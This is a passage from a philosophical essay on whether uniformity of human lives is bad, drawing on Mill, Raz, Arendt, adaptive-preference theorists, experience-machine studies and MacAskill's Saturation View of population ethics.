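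Elsewhere Mill praises difference more directly. He wants the public to welcome differences between people even when they bring no improvement, and he says that in his own age the mere refusal to bend to custom is a service. He mostly has further benefits in mind, such as that eccentric people loosen the grip of public opinion and that meeting someone unlike ourselves can make us notice our own faults. He comes closest to valuing variety for itself when he says that cultivating what is individual makes people a "noble and beautiful object of contemplation". That beauty benefits whoever contemplates it, or perhaps nobody in particular. When Mill explains what individuality does for the person who has it, he writes about choice and growth, and at one point he explicitly equates individuality with development.

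Mill took that idea from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman who wrote *The Limits of State Action* in the early 1790s. Humboldt held that the purpose of a human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible into a consistent whole. In the passage Mill quotes, Humboldt says this requires freedom and "a variety of situations". He thought that even a free and self-reliant person would develop less in monotonous surroundings.

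Humboldt's second condition lets a defender of freedom criticise a uniform society even if it never punishes anyone. Mill applied it to Victorian England. He wrote that people of different ranks and trades had once lived in practically different worlds, but now read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same things. He thought education, commerce and better communications were making them more alike. His evidence is poor, consisting largely of impressions of his own country and the claim, which historians now reject, that the whole of "the East" had no history because custom ruled there. The argument about unused faculties does not depend on this evidence.

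### Raz on having enough to choose from

Mill does not say how much choice a person needs. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz was more specific in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he set three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (as listed in Davradou and Wood, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, 2000).

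Raz used two invented cases to explain what makes a range of options adequate. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has enough food, and once he gets used to the place he does not suffer, but his only choices are ones like whether to eat now or a little later, or whether to scratch his left ear. A woman is alone on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive, and she never has a chance to think about anything else.

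The man makes choices all day, but they are all trivial, while almost every choice the woman makes could kill her. Raz concluded that an autonomous person needs both large and small decisions to make, and that most of the time the need to stay alive must not dictate them. The options also have to differ from one another. A buyer who can choose among hundreds of identical houses in identical positions has less choice than one who can choose between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

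Raz used "independence" to mean freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes away options, while manipulation distorts how a person forms preferences and makes decisions. A state that conditioned its children to want only one life would therefore violate their independence even if they were free to leave.

Suppose a state permits only one way of life, in which everyone farms, marries at 20 and follows the official religion, though people may decide what to cook and which hymns to sing. Like the man in the pit, its citizens have only trivial choices. If the state also kills anyone who tries to leave, a citizen who plans to escape will live like the hounded woman. The government could offer 40 kinds of farm, but these options would be too similar to give citizens a real choice, like identical houses on a street. Even if the permitted life were comfortable and admirable, the citizens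 would still have had no part in making it theirs.

A government that enforces sameness usually claims to forbid only bad ways of living. Raz's view makes this claim harder to answer, because he held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. On his view, closing off worthless lives takes no valuable autonomy from anyone as long as a range of good ones remains, so he has to reply that the government has forbidden good lives too. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that he went too far in denying that bad options matter. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, likewise holds that at least some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. If these critics are right, people can lose something even when the government has judged every way of life correctly.

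Wall also thinks that an adequate range of options requires much more than philosophers commonly suppose, and that there is no plausible case for providing one to everybody. If so, many people in liberal countries lack an adequate range too, and a uniform society differs from theirs in degree.

Traditional communities raise a different problem. Replying to critics a few years after the book, Raz allowed that there could be societies without repression in which custom settled people's careers and parents arranged their marriages, yet people spent their lives on worthwhile things. He thought autonomy essential to people in modern societies, where work and marriage already presuppose individual choice. By his conditions, a villager with only one way of life open to her is not autonomous, but it does not follow that she is worse off. The concession is sensible, since it would be strange to think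 that nobody lived well before people chose their careers. But it means that a lack of choice does not always harm people.

### Arendt on total domination

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political thinker who fled the Nazis, wrote about regimes that left people far less freedom than Raz's villagers have. In her chapter *Ideology and Terror*, she contrasts Nazi and Stalinist rule with ordinary tyranny. A tyrant destroys the laws that protect people but leaves a "desert" of fear and suspicion in which they can still move a little. Total terror is like a "band of iron" that presses people together until they seem to have become one gigantic man.

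Arendt argued that totalitarian rulers, unlike tyrants, cannot relax once they have beaten their opponents, because they mean to carry out a supposed law of Nature or History and to manufacture a new mankind. Terror becomes total only when nobody is left to oppose it. Its real obstacle, in her view, is that people keep being born, and each of them may begin something that no theory of history predicted. She called this ability to begin something new spontaneity and considered it the source of all freedom.

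Hannah Arendt regarded the concentration camps as laboratories for destroying human spontaneity. The regime first took away its victims' legal standing by imprisoning people who had committed no crime and holding them outside the ordinary law. Then it made conscience useless. Arendt gives the example of a mother whom the Nazis forced to choose which of her children they would kill. Even martyrdom lost its meaning, because no one would learn what the victims had done. Finally, the guards attacked individuality with shaved heads, crowding and torture, until prisoners could only react. *Hannah Arendt, Totalitarianism, and the Social Sciences* describes the intended result as a person trained to be superfluous, without reflection or spontaneity.

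Arendt argues in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that totalitarian education aimed to destroy people's capacity to form convictions, rather than mainly to produce believers. Heinrich Himmler chose candidates for the SS from photographs, by racial criteria, so their opinions made no difference. She also explains why loyal communists confessed to crimes they had not committed. The accused man already believed that the Party was always right about history, and the Party told him that history required it to punish certain crimes, for which it needed criminals. Refusing to confess would contradict the belief on which he had built his life, so he made himself confess.

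Arendt's later book, *The Human Condition*, shows more clearly what she thought these regimes were attacking. In it she treats politics as something that happens among plural human beings, each able to act and start something new. In a passage that The Marginalian (2017) reprints, she says that lifeless objects are merely separate from one another, that living things also vary, and that only human beings can express their distinctness, by speaking and acting. She thought this distinctness was compatible with equality. *Hannah Arendt and the Notion of Plurality* quotes her view that the equality people share shows itself only in how distinct they are from one another.

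By this standard, prisoners with very different temperaments have lost their plurality if none of them can act. A thousand people with the same temperament would seem to keep some plurality if each could still surprise the others. Arendt therefore gives more support to the view that freedom matters than to Kahane's view that difference matters.

Arendt's account is hard to apply beyond the regimes she had in mind. Understanding Society's *Is “totalitarianism” a thing?* (2020) argues that she never clearly defines totalitarianism as a working political system. The prisoners also suffered hunger, torture and murder, so we cannot learn from the camps how bad it would be to lose spontaneity alone. She also doubted that even these regimes had removed the love of freedom from people's hearts. A strict village leaves its members private lives and friendships of their own, so calling it totalitarian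 would ignore the distinction she cared about most.

### People who want what they are given

The rulers in *Brave New World* do not need terror to keep control, because the citizens like their lives. Mill had noticed a milder form of this among the Victorians. He said it never occurred to them to want anything that was not customary, so they were not sacrificing their own inclinations to custom.

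The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied this kind of desire in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied desires has to say that the fox loses nothing by going without them, although he would want them if he could get them. Elster called such preferences adaptive and argued that a theory of justice should not take people's wants as given when a lack of options may have produced them.

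Elster did not call every change of taste adaptive. A Stoic who trains herself to want less does so knowingly, whereas the fox who decides the grapes are sour changes his preference without noticing. Someone who tries city life and goes home to her village may simply have learned what she likes. Elster proposed that if a person wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped that desire. In a society with one permitted way of life, no one's desire for that life can pass this test. This does not prove that their desires are adaptive, since some of them might choose the same life anyway, but neither they nor anyone else can tell from their contentment whether they would.

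The economist Amartya Sen raised the same worry about measuring poverty. He cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows in India were an especially deprived group. Sen concluded that deprived people may learn to complain little. Because the survey recorded how people described their health, not what they wanted, it is better evidence against trusting people's reports that they are content than against satisfying their desires.

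Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who worked with Sen, described a labourer named Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for most of her life. Only men could move on to better-paid work there. Jayamma regarded this as the way things were and did not protest. Nussbaum argued that governments should secure a list of capabilities for everyone, whether or not they ask, including bodily health and the ability to plan one's own life. She wanted people to decide for themselves whether to use these capabilities, so a woman with an education and a real right to leave could still choose a traditional marriage.

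In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warns against dismissing what deprived people say they want. A woman who always eats last may care about food as much as anyone, and may have worked out that her husband's goodwill protects her better than more food would. She is making the best of bad options, and an aid worker who treats her as unable to think for herself insults her. Khader considers a person's preference adaptive in the worrying sense only if it conflicts with their basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to deliberate with the person before they intervene.

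Khader's warning applies to anyone who declares the members of a uniform community brainwashed. She locates the problem in lost flourishing rather than lost autonomy, so if the members are healthy, educated and well loved, she gives no clear reason to distrust their wishes. This creates a difficulty for defenders of freedom, who have to claim that even these members are missing something because they never had the chance to want anything else.

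### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine bears on whether contentment could make up for lost freedom. He thought people would refuse a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured. Philosophers have since tried to find out how many people would refuse, and why.

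Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who preferred reality seemed to reject part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

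In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent chose it when a maximum-security prison awaited them, and 50 per cent when they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people cling to the life they know, whether or not it is real. But he had only about 24 students in each group, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one student.

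Weijers then tried to remove this bias towards the familiar. He asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine for him, which is too close to an even split to tell apart in a group that size. In *There's No Place Like Home*, a set of conference slides, Weijers (2019) attributes 16 points of the 40-point shift from Nozick's version to tidying up the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to neutralising the status quo.

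Boris's machine life was also much more pleasant than his real one, so students who valued reality might still have valued the extra pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The two studies suggest that most people place some value on reality and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. To the extent that such judgements are evidence at all, they count against strict hedonism, but they do not show that contentment could never outweigh what a conditioned citizen has lost.

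These experiments were mostly about reality, and only one change that Weijers made between two rounds bears directly on freedom. In 2011 his story said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students, about 60 per cent, chose the machine for Boris. The later version said that the decisions only felt autonomous, and 55 per cent chose it. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it gives no sign that the students cared much whether Boris really decided anything, although they may have paid little attention to one clause in a long story.

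The machine is also a poor model of a uniform society, because people in it lose things that contented conformists keep, such as real friends and pride in bread they have actually baked. Company seems to matter a great deal. In Weijers's 2019 slides, 42 per cent of 140 online participants said they should accept a place in a machine, but 68 per cent of another 101 said so when told that all their family and friends had already plugged in. Huxley's soma is more like the pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested in 2018, which improves how people feel and leaves them in touch with the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 53 per cent favoured the pill, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. Someone can therefore refuse to enter Nozick's machine and still see little wrong with a happy, uniform town.

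### When everyone freely chooses the same life

In a hypothetical valley, the schools teach many ways of living and the roads are open. Every young adult goes away for a few years, tries other things, and then comes home to keep bees like everyone else. They have exercised all of Mill's faculties and met Raz's three conditions, and nobody has stopped them from beginning anything new. A defender of freedom therefore has no complaint about their lives, however alike they are. Kahane's Identicals are the extreme case of this kind of sameness.

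Mill would probably not have believed that such a valley could exist. If people's minds vary as much as their feet, complete agreement about how to live suggests that someone is putting hidden pressure on them. This is a good reason to suspect uniformity in real societies, but the suspicion could be mistaken.

The beekeepers' children are a harder case. As Raz stressed, many options exist only because other people keep them going. Nobody can become a cellist without teachers and instrument makers, or a monk without a monastery. If a whole generation keeps bees, the other trades in the valley may die out, and the children will have less to choose from than their parents had. A defender of freedom can object on the children's behalf, even though their parents chose freely and coerced nobody. But she has no objection left if the children can still learn other trades elsewhere and they too return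 to beekeeping.

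## The view that variety makes the world better

Someone can regret that the beekeeping valley contains only one kind of life, even if each generation freely chooses that life and is happy with it. On this view the loss is impersonal, because a uniform world is worse than a varied one even if everyone in the uniform world has an excellent life.

### The principle of plenitude

Theologians and philosophers first reached this idea by asking why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would make beetles and moss when he could have made only angels. According to the principle of plenitude, such a God would want many kinds of worthwhile being, not just the best kind. MacAskill finds versions of the idea in Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, cite Aquinas's remark that even though angels are better than stones, it doesn't follow that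 two angels are better than one angel and one stone.

Aquinas only says that an inference fails, so a person could agree with him and still prefer the two angels. The principle also concerned kinds of creature more than differences among people, so a God who wanted every species to exist might still have made all humans alike.

### A planet nobody will visit

A defender of variety who doesn't appeal to God's point of view needs another way to set human interests aside. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks what we would hope is true of a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects most readers to prefer life to bare rock, and reefs and forests to microbes alone, and to hope for beings who can make art, invent jokes and wonder about the stars. He also expects readers to hope that these beings do not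 all share the same values and ideas.

Schwitzgebel also values variety in moral opinions, within limits. He thinks many moral dilemmas have no single best answer, and that we cannot neatly separate a farmer's or an athlete's moral values from the rest of their way of life. He also denies that variety matters only because it is beautiful, since beauty needs at least an imagined spectator.

He admits that he has not argued for any of this, only described it vividly in the hope that readers already agree. Veit, another philosopher, objects that it is too easy to take the things we happen to value and call them good in themselves. The same objection applies equally to happiness, so it gives no special reason to doubt the value of variety.

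A reader may prefer the varied planet in Schwitzgebel's example because its inhabitants are better off. He imagines them arguing, collaborating and making friends across their disagreements, and most people would enjoy such a life. To test whether variety has impersonal value, we would have to compare a varied planet with a uniform one whose inhabitants fare equally well.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

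Baum and Owe begin with objects that have no welfare. In their first thought experiment, the universe is about to be destroyed, and humanity can save only what it puts into one indestructible space capsule. They would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They may prefer this only because the objects would be the last relics of humanity, so they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know nothing except that they differ. They still prefer one of each, even if a random process fills the capsule. They would also prefer a more varied group of three people, if the people's lives would go equally well either way.

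Their second case is a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. They tentatively conclude that putting things in it would be good. They suspect the fear of too much diversity comes from art, which can be messy, and from ecosystems, which can stop working. For 100 objects, though, they would choose 80 to 90 types rather than 100, so that some types were more common than others and the overall pattern was varied too.

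In the third case, a genie offers to arrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement might be one ideal pattern repeated everywhere. Baum and Owe disagree about how much well-being to give up for less repetition. One would give up none and would use diversity only to choose between arrangements with equal well-being, while the other would give up a little. Neither could say much against a uniform society whose members were considerably happier than they would be in a varied one.

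They also discuss a case much closer to enforced sameness, in which Neil Levy imagined an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. The people who go through it may well benefit, but many of us would regret the disappearance of their culture. Levy doubted that the value of diversity could explain this regret, because a world with many cultures is only slightly less diverse after losing one.

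### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill would give up more for variety. His April 2026 draft is in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different people or different numbers of people. The draft grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and the two plan to turn it into a joint paper.

MacAskill describes two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, they differ greatly in body, personality, interests and accomplishments. All of them live very well, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. He thinks Variety is better, although everyone in Homogeneity is at least as well off as anyone in Variety.

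MacAskill says people have not yet faced such a clean choice, because institutions that tried to enforce uniformity also tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could change that, if a computer program could have experiences. A future civilisation could then search for the design that produced the most welfare from a given amount of energy and material, and run enormous numbers of perfect copies. Under almost every existing theory in population ethics, it should do so. He calls this the Monoculture Problem.

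It follows from two principles that nearly all these theories share. According to Pareto, one world is better than another with the same individuals if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. According to Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of individuals at each level of welfare are equally good. In a tiny version of Variety, for example, Ada might have a welfare of 10, Ben 9 and Cleo 8.

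1. Raise Ben and Cleo to 10 without changing what kind of lives they lead. Call the result Variety*. Nobody has lost anything and two people have gained, so by Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
2. Compare Variety* with Homogeneity, which contains three copies of Ada. Each world has three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Since Variety* is better than Variety, and Homogeneity is exactly as good as Variety*, Homogeneity is better than Variety.

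Anyone who prefers Variety must reject at least one of the two principles. MacAskill rejects both in their general form, but in this derivation he denies only Anonymity. He can accept the first step because Ben and Cleo keep their own kinds of life and do better at them. He rejects the second step because three people at 10 may be living three kinds of life or only one. He keeps restricted versions of both principles for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

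He argues for preferring Variety partly through examples. In one, a world could contain a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humanity has known. But a slightly better moment is possible with the same resources, so the world repeats that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. He finds this a tremendous loss. He also thinks the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and that the same may be true of lives or experiences. He acknowledges that variety also helps people make discoveries and hedge against mistakes about value, but doubts that this fully explains the intuition.

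### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill sorts experiences into types by their qualities, such as whether they are joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex. An experience's type does not include how good it is for the person who has it. The types form a landscape with similar ones close together, which he compares to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and, more weakly, to lamps nearby. He calls the current intensity and the resulting brightness illumination. The first experiences in a dark region brighten it noticeably, but later ones add less and less, and the region's brightness approaches a maximum that it never reaches. The value of a world depends on how much of the wheel is lit and how brightly.

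In the draft's appendix, a world w is a list of pairs (t, u), where t is the type of an experience and u its welfare. The positive intensity at any point s on the landscape is

I⁺(s) = Σ f(u) · σ(t, s), summed over all pairs with u > 0.

The function f turns welfare into intensity, and by default f(u) is simply u. The weight σ(t, s) is 1 at the experience's own type, falls as types become less similar, and is 0 beyond a certain distance, which can be greater for better experiences. A saturation function φ then turns intensity into illumination:

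L⁺(s) = φ(I⁺(s)).

It starts at 0 and rises towards 1, and it is concave, which means that equal additions of intensity produce smaller and smaller additions of illumination. The same procedure for bad experiences gives L⁻(s). The value of the world is

V(w) = ∫ C(s) L⁺(s) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) L⁻(s) dμ(s).

C(s) is the most value available at point s, and μ measures the size of each region. The integrals add up illumination across the landscape, and the formula subtracts the sum for bad experiences from the sum for good ones. Because C has a finite total, no world can be better than a certain limit. MacAskill also assumes that no single type can light the whole landscape, so a world of copies of one type always falls well short of that limit.

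### Four lives of one type, or of four

An illustration, which is not from the draft, shows how a lower total welfare can have a higher value. It counts whole lives and assumes that types do not affect one another. A type whose lives have a combined welfare of w contributes 100w/(w + 100) to the overall value.

| World | Simple total of welfare | Value with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Four lives at 10, all of one type | 40 | 28.6 |
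| Four lives at 9, each of its own type | 36 | 33.0 |

In the uniform world, w is 40, which gives 4,000/140, or about 28.6. In the varied world, each of the four types contributes 900/109, or about 8.26, for a total of 33.0. The first life in the uniform world adds 9.1 and the fourth adds only 5.5, although both people are equally well off. The varied world would remain better as long as each inhabitant's welfare stayed above about 7.7.

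This curve bends much earlier than MacAskill wants. He prefers "soft saturation", in which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are an enormous number of near-duplicates. In his replies to comments, he says that a second blissful copy adds almost as much as the first. He contrasts his view with a theory that Nick Bostrom argued against, on which two identical experiences are really one, so a copy adds nothing.

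Soft saturation makes the view more believable but nearly useless for criticising any society that has existed. MacAskill considers a curve on which a type would need 10³⁶ replicas for its value to get halfway to its limit. If eight billion people each had one experience every second for 80 years, they would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ experiences. Even if these were all the same, they would lose almost no value to saturation. On such a curve, MacAskill would have hardly any impersonal reason to object to a uniform country, or even a uniform Earth.

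### Whether the copies live as well

One reader of MacAskill's summary doubts that people in Homogeneity could be as well off as he supposes. If each is a copy of the best-off person in Variety, each remembers friends who do not exist in her world. If we remove these false memories, she still lives among people exactly like herself, which sounds dull. On most theories of well-being except hedonism, either the false memories or the sameness might make her life worse. So we may prefer Variety because it is better for the people in it.

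Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, had already described a case that avoids this problem. A spacefaring society sends frozen embryos to other stars, where each colony will hold about a million people. It can send every colony the same million embryos or send each a different million. Identical colonies are easier to produce, so choosing them would mean more colonies and more total well-being. Every colonist has real neighbours who differ from her, and nobody minds that near-copies of her community live around other stars. Livermore still sees a reason to favour a smaller number of unique colonies, because their inhabitants would have a wider range of experiences.

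Many readers will find this case less disturbing than Homogeneity. Another of MacAskill's commenters considered copying an improved Earth over and over, and did not think the result obviously worse than a more varied universe. If readers object less once the people in a world have different friends and neighbours, their original reaction was probably partly concern for those people.

It also matters whether we count lives or experiences. Livermore imagines two worlds, each containing Abe, Betty and Caleb. In one, all three have experiences X, Y and Z, in that order. In the other, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so if we count experiences, the worlds are equally diverse, even though everyone in the first leads the same life. Livermore prefers to count lives. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences,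 which means that people who were all alike but each had many different experiences could score as well as a population of different specialists.

### Who draws the map

The Saturation View has advantages that have little to do with sameness, and MacAskill treats them as evidence for it. Many theories imply what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill avoids this by assuming that barely good experiences can add only a limited amount of value, however many there are. The view also puts a ceiling on total value, so a tiny chance of an immense reward cannot always outweigh a certain good outcome.

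Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill built the map to fit his own moral intuitions. He openly describes types, distances and the rest as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse). He does offer some independent support, such as the point that there may be no barely pleasant form of creative insight. But the formula cannot settle whether a quiet life of prayer and a quiet life of beekeeping are two types or nearly one, so someone has to decide, and the value of the world may depend on the answer.

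An infinite universe poses another difficulty for this view. If the universe already contains every type of good experience infinitely many times, nothing we do can make the world better. MacAskill acknowledges that this may be our situation. He leans towards a version of the view that uses infinitesimal numbers, in which one more good life still makes the world better, but only infinitesimally.

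### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. If the same four people exist in both worlds of the illustration above, each person's welfare falls from 10 to 9, yet the world supposedly improves. The added variety does not compensate any of them, since their welfare scores already include whatever they enjoy about it.

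MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what each person gains. A strict believer in the Pareto principle would also have to deny that art, knowledge or an unspoiled landscape could have any value apart from people's welfare. This is true, and it will reassure someone who already values those things for their own sake. But a welfarist denies that variety or any of these things has value apart from welfare, so she can accept the comparison without changing her mind.

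He also compares the world to a single life. A person who chooses many wonderful experiences over repeating the best one endlessly makes some of her moments less good than they could have been. He says there is no real complaint to make on behalf of those moments, because her life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people are not morally deep, we can reason the same way about everyone's lives, as though all beings were parts of one collective person.

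The comparison is incomplete because nobody lives the whole of a varied world in the way that the woman who chooses a varied life lives the whole of hers. MacAskill can fix this by treating the collective person as a real person, but then variety would be good *for* that person and the loss would no longer be impersonal.

Thornley's objection is weaker when the two worlds would contain different people. A civilisation deciding which digital minds to create makes nobody worse off by creating a varied population instead of copies of the happiest mind. The objection is strongest in an existing community, where particular people would have to give something up to make the world more varied.

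### Tycoons and rare lives

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asked whether the view favours inequality. Suppose a billion people live equally good, ordinary lives, and some extra resources become available. Since ordinary lives are already common and there are no tycoons, the view might imply that it is better to create one tycoon than to share the resources.

MacAskill accepts that this can happen. But he points out that giving someone more welfare does not in itself change her type, so making her richer adds variety only if it also changes the nature of her life. On this view, inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same, and one version of the view counts it as a loss. He compares the tycoon's world to an unequal world with great art, which someone who values art might prefer to an equal world without any.

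His reply rules out valuing inequality for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Buterin's example, because a tycoon's life really is unlike a shopkeeper's. A related problem is whom to help. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Valuing diversity gives us a reason to save the small group, though Livermore thinks equal respect for people may outweigh it. A major reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences is that he wants to avoid favouring people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

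### Varied and uniform suffering

If near-duplicate joys count for less, perhaps near-duplicate pains should too. MacAskill imagines a Diverse Hell, where every victim suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of Diverse Hell's worst-off victim. He has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse, although its victims suffer slightly less on average. Baum and Owe struggled with a similar choice and tentatively preferred a single type of excruciating pain. Livermore thinks suffering should count the same whether it is common or rare.

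MacAskill replies that people who see no difference between varied and uniform suffering can still accept his view, if they count many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. This solves the problem of the two hells, but not the one he calls "cheap suffering". If the badness of suffering also approaches a limit, then once there is enough suffering, adding a vast amount more makes the world only slightly worse. A barely good new life could even outweigh the added suffering.

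MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats very bad worlds. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia. With soft saturation and a very distant limit, additional suffering would count for little only in astronomically large populations. Even so, it is hard to believe that a prisoner's agony could matter less to the world because many others had already suffered in the same way.

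### Readers who would choose the copies

Some readers think Homogeneity is the best possible future. MacAskill accepts that his view will probably not persuade them, but he asks whether, given an extremely long life, they would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences or the single best moment over and over, without ever getting bored. He thinks many people would choose the range.

Some people who prefer a varied life to one repeated moment may do so because the repetition would leave out things they want in their own lives, such as a friendship that deepens over years or a skill that improves. Each person in Homogeneity can have these things, because MacAskill imagines copies of whole lives there, not of single moments. A preference for variety within one life is therefore poor evidence that different people should live differently.

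### Variety as a moral public good

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each person is tempted to let others pay. MacAskill suggests that diversity could be a moral public good. If future beings all tried to make their own lives as good as possible, they might settle on the same best life. But if they also valued variety, they might all prefer an arrangement where different groups lived very differently.

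The earlier illustration shows how this might happen. Suppose four people can each have either a life of the same type with welfare 10 or a life of her own type with welfare 9. Each cares a quarter as much about the value of the world as about her own welfare. If one person switches alone, the value of the world rises from 28.6 to 31.3. A quarter of that gain is about 0.7, less than the point of welfare she would lose, so she doesn't switch. If three switch together, the value rises from 28.6 to 33.9. A quarter of that gain is about 1.3, more than the point each of them loses, so even those required to switch prefer the arrangement by their own standards.

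This gives a defender of variety a response to the case of the beekeepers, who converged freely and so gave a defender of freedom nothing to object to. But the agreement works only if the beekeepers care about variety in the world. If they do not, a government that assigned them different lives would burden them for the sake of something they do not see as good, and a defender of freedom would object to that as much as to enforced sameness.

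### No loss in the uniform lives

MacAskill stipulates that everyone in Homogeneity has an excellent life, and he locates the loss in the absence of other kinds of life. His view therefore leaves open whether uniform people are missing something. When one of Kahane's Identicals becomes different, Kahane sees a momentous improvement for her, but MacAskill can count only a small improvement in the world.

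On this view, sameness makes the world worse without making anyone's life worse, so a woman in Homogeneity could not complain that it had harmed her. She might still regret that the universe contained so few kinds of life, much as she might regret the extinction of a bird she had never seen. But making the universe more varied might require her or someone else to accept a slightly worse life.

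## The view that variety is useful

A welfarist who sees no value in variety for its own sake can still object to the beekeeping valley. Some of the beekeepers might have been happier as potters if there had been potters to learn from. If a disease kills the bees, their grandchildren might suffer more because nobody remembers how to do anything else. On this view, variety has instrumental value, so a society needs only as much of it as benefits people.

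### Experiments in living

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that because people are fallible, there should be different "experiments of living", and that people should learn what a way of life is worth by trying it. He expected few of these experiments to improve on existing practice, but he thought human life would stagnate without them.

When someone lives differently, she and her neighbours see how it goes, and others then copy, adapt or avoid what she did. Failures are useful too, because a commune that breaks up over money gives the next one a reason to settle its accounts early.

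Mill had been the subject of one such experiment. His *Autobiography* describes how his father trained him from early childhood to be a reformer like the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months. Wordsworth's poems helped him to recover, and he concluded that his education had neglected his feelings. If everyone in England had lived and written like Bentham, Mill might have been just as miserable, but he would have had much more trouble discovering what was missing.

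A uniform society has no groups that live differently to compare. Suppose everyone in a country marries at 20, and a third of them are unhappy at 40. Early marriage may be to blame, or perhaps a third of people are unhappy at 40 wherever they live. If people in one district married at 30 and fewer of them were unhappy, that would suggest early marriage was to blame, but only weakly, because the district might also be richer.

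The country could instead study foreigners or its own past, if the government let people read honest accounts of them. It could also send a few hundred volunteers to live differently and report back. Mill's method therefore requires only some people to live differently. Once the results are in, everybody might adopt the way of life that did best. Mill would have expected the results to differ from person to person, but that is a separate claim about people.

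### Moral specialists

People can experiment with moral priorities as well as with marriage and work. In *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (2025), the philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Olivia Bailey suggest that a community may do better when good people disagree about what matters most. The text is Nguyen's outline of a paper they are still writing, and he warns that it contains no conclusive argument.

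Nguyen and Bailey are interested in a division of labour between people who disagree about the goal, unlike an ordinary one, where people share a goal and split up the work. For example, when a student plagiarises an essay, one teacher wants to report and punish her, and another wants to talk to her and give her a second chance. A teacher can't always combine the two approaches and choose whichever suits the case, because some moral temperaments get in each other's way. A fierce campaigner against injustice is quick to notice wrongs and slow to notice excuses, while a forgiving person is the reverse. If each temperament is worth having and nobody can have both, only a community can have both.

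Specialists are also easier to rely on. In graduate school, Nguyen had one adviser who adjusted comments to Nguyen's mood and another who bluntly told him everything that was wrong with his papers. He knew to see the first when he was feeling low and the second when he needed to know whether a paper was any good.

Nguyen and Bailey take a further argument from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. If every scientist worked on the theory with the most evidence behind it, nobody would pursue the less likely theories, some of which turn out to be right. The same may be true of moral ideas. Schwitzgebel, who summarises their draft in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, expects the majority of unusual moral visions to be mistaken, but points out that the first people who wanted to abolish slavery also had such a vision.

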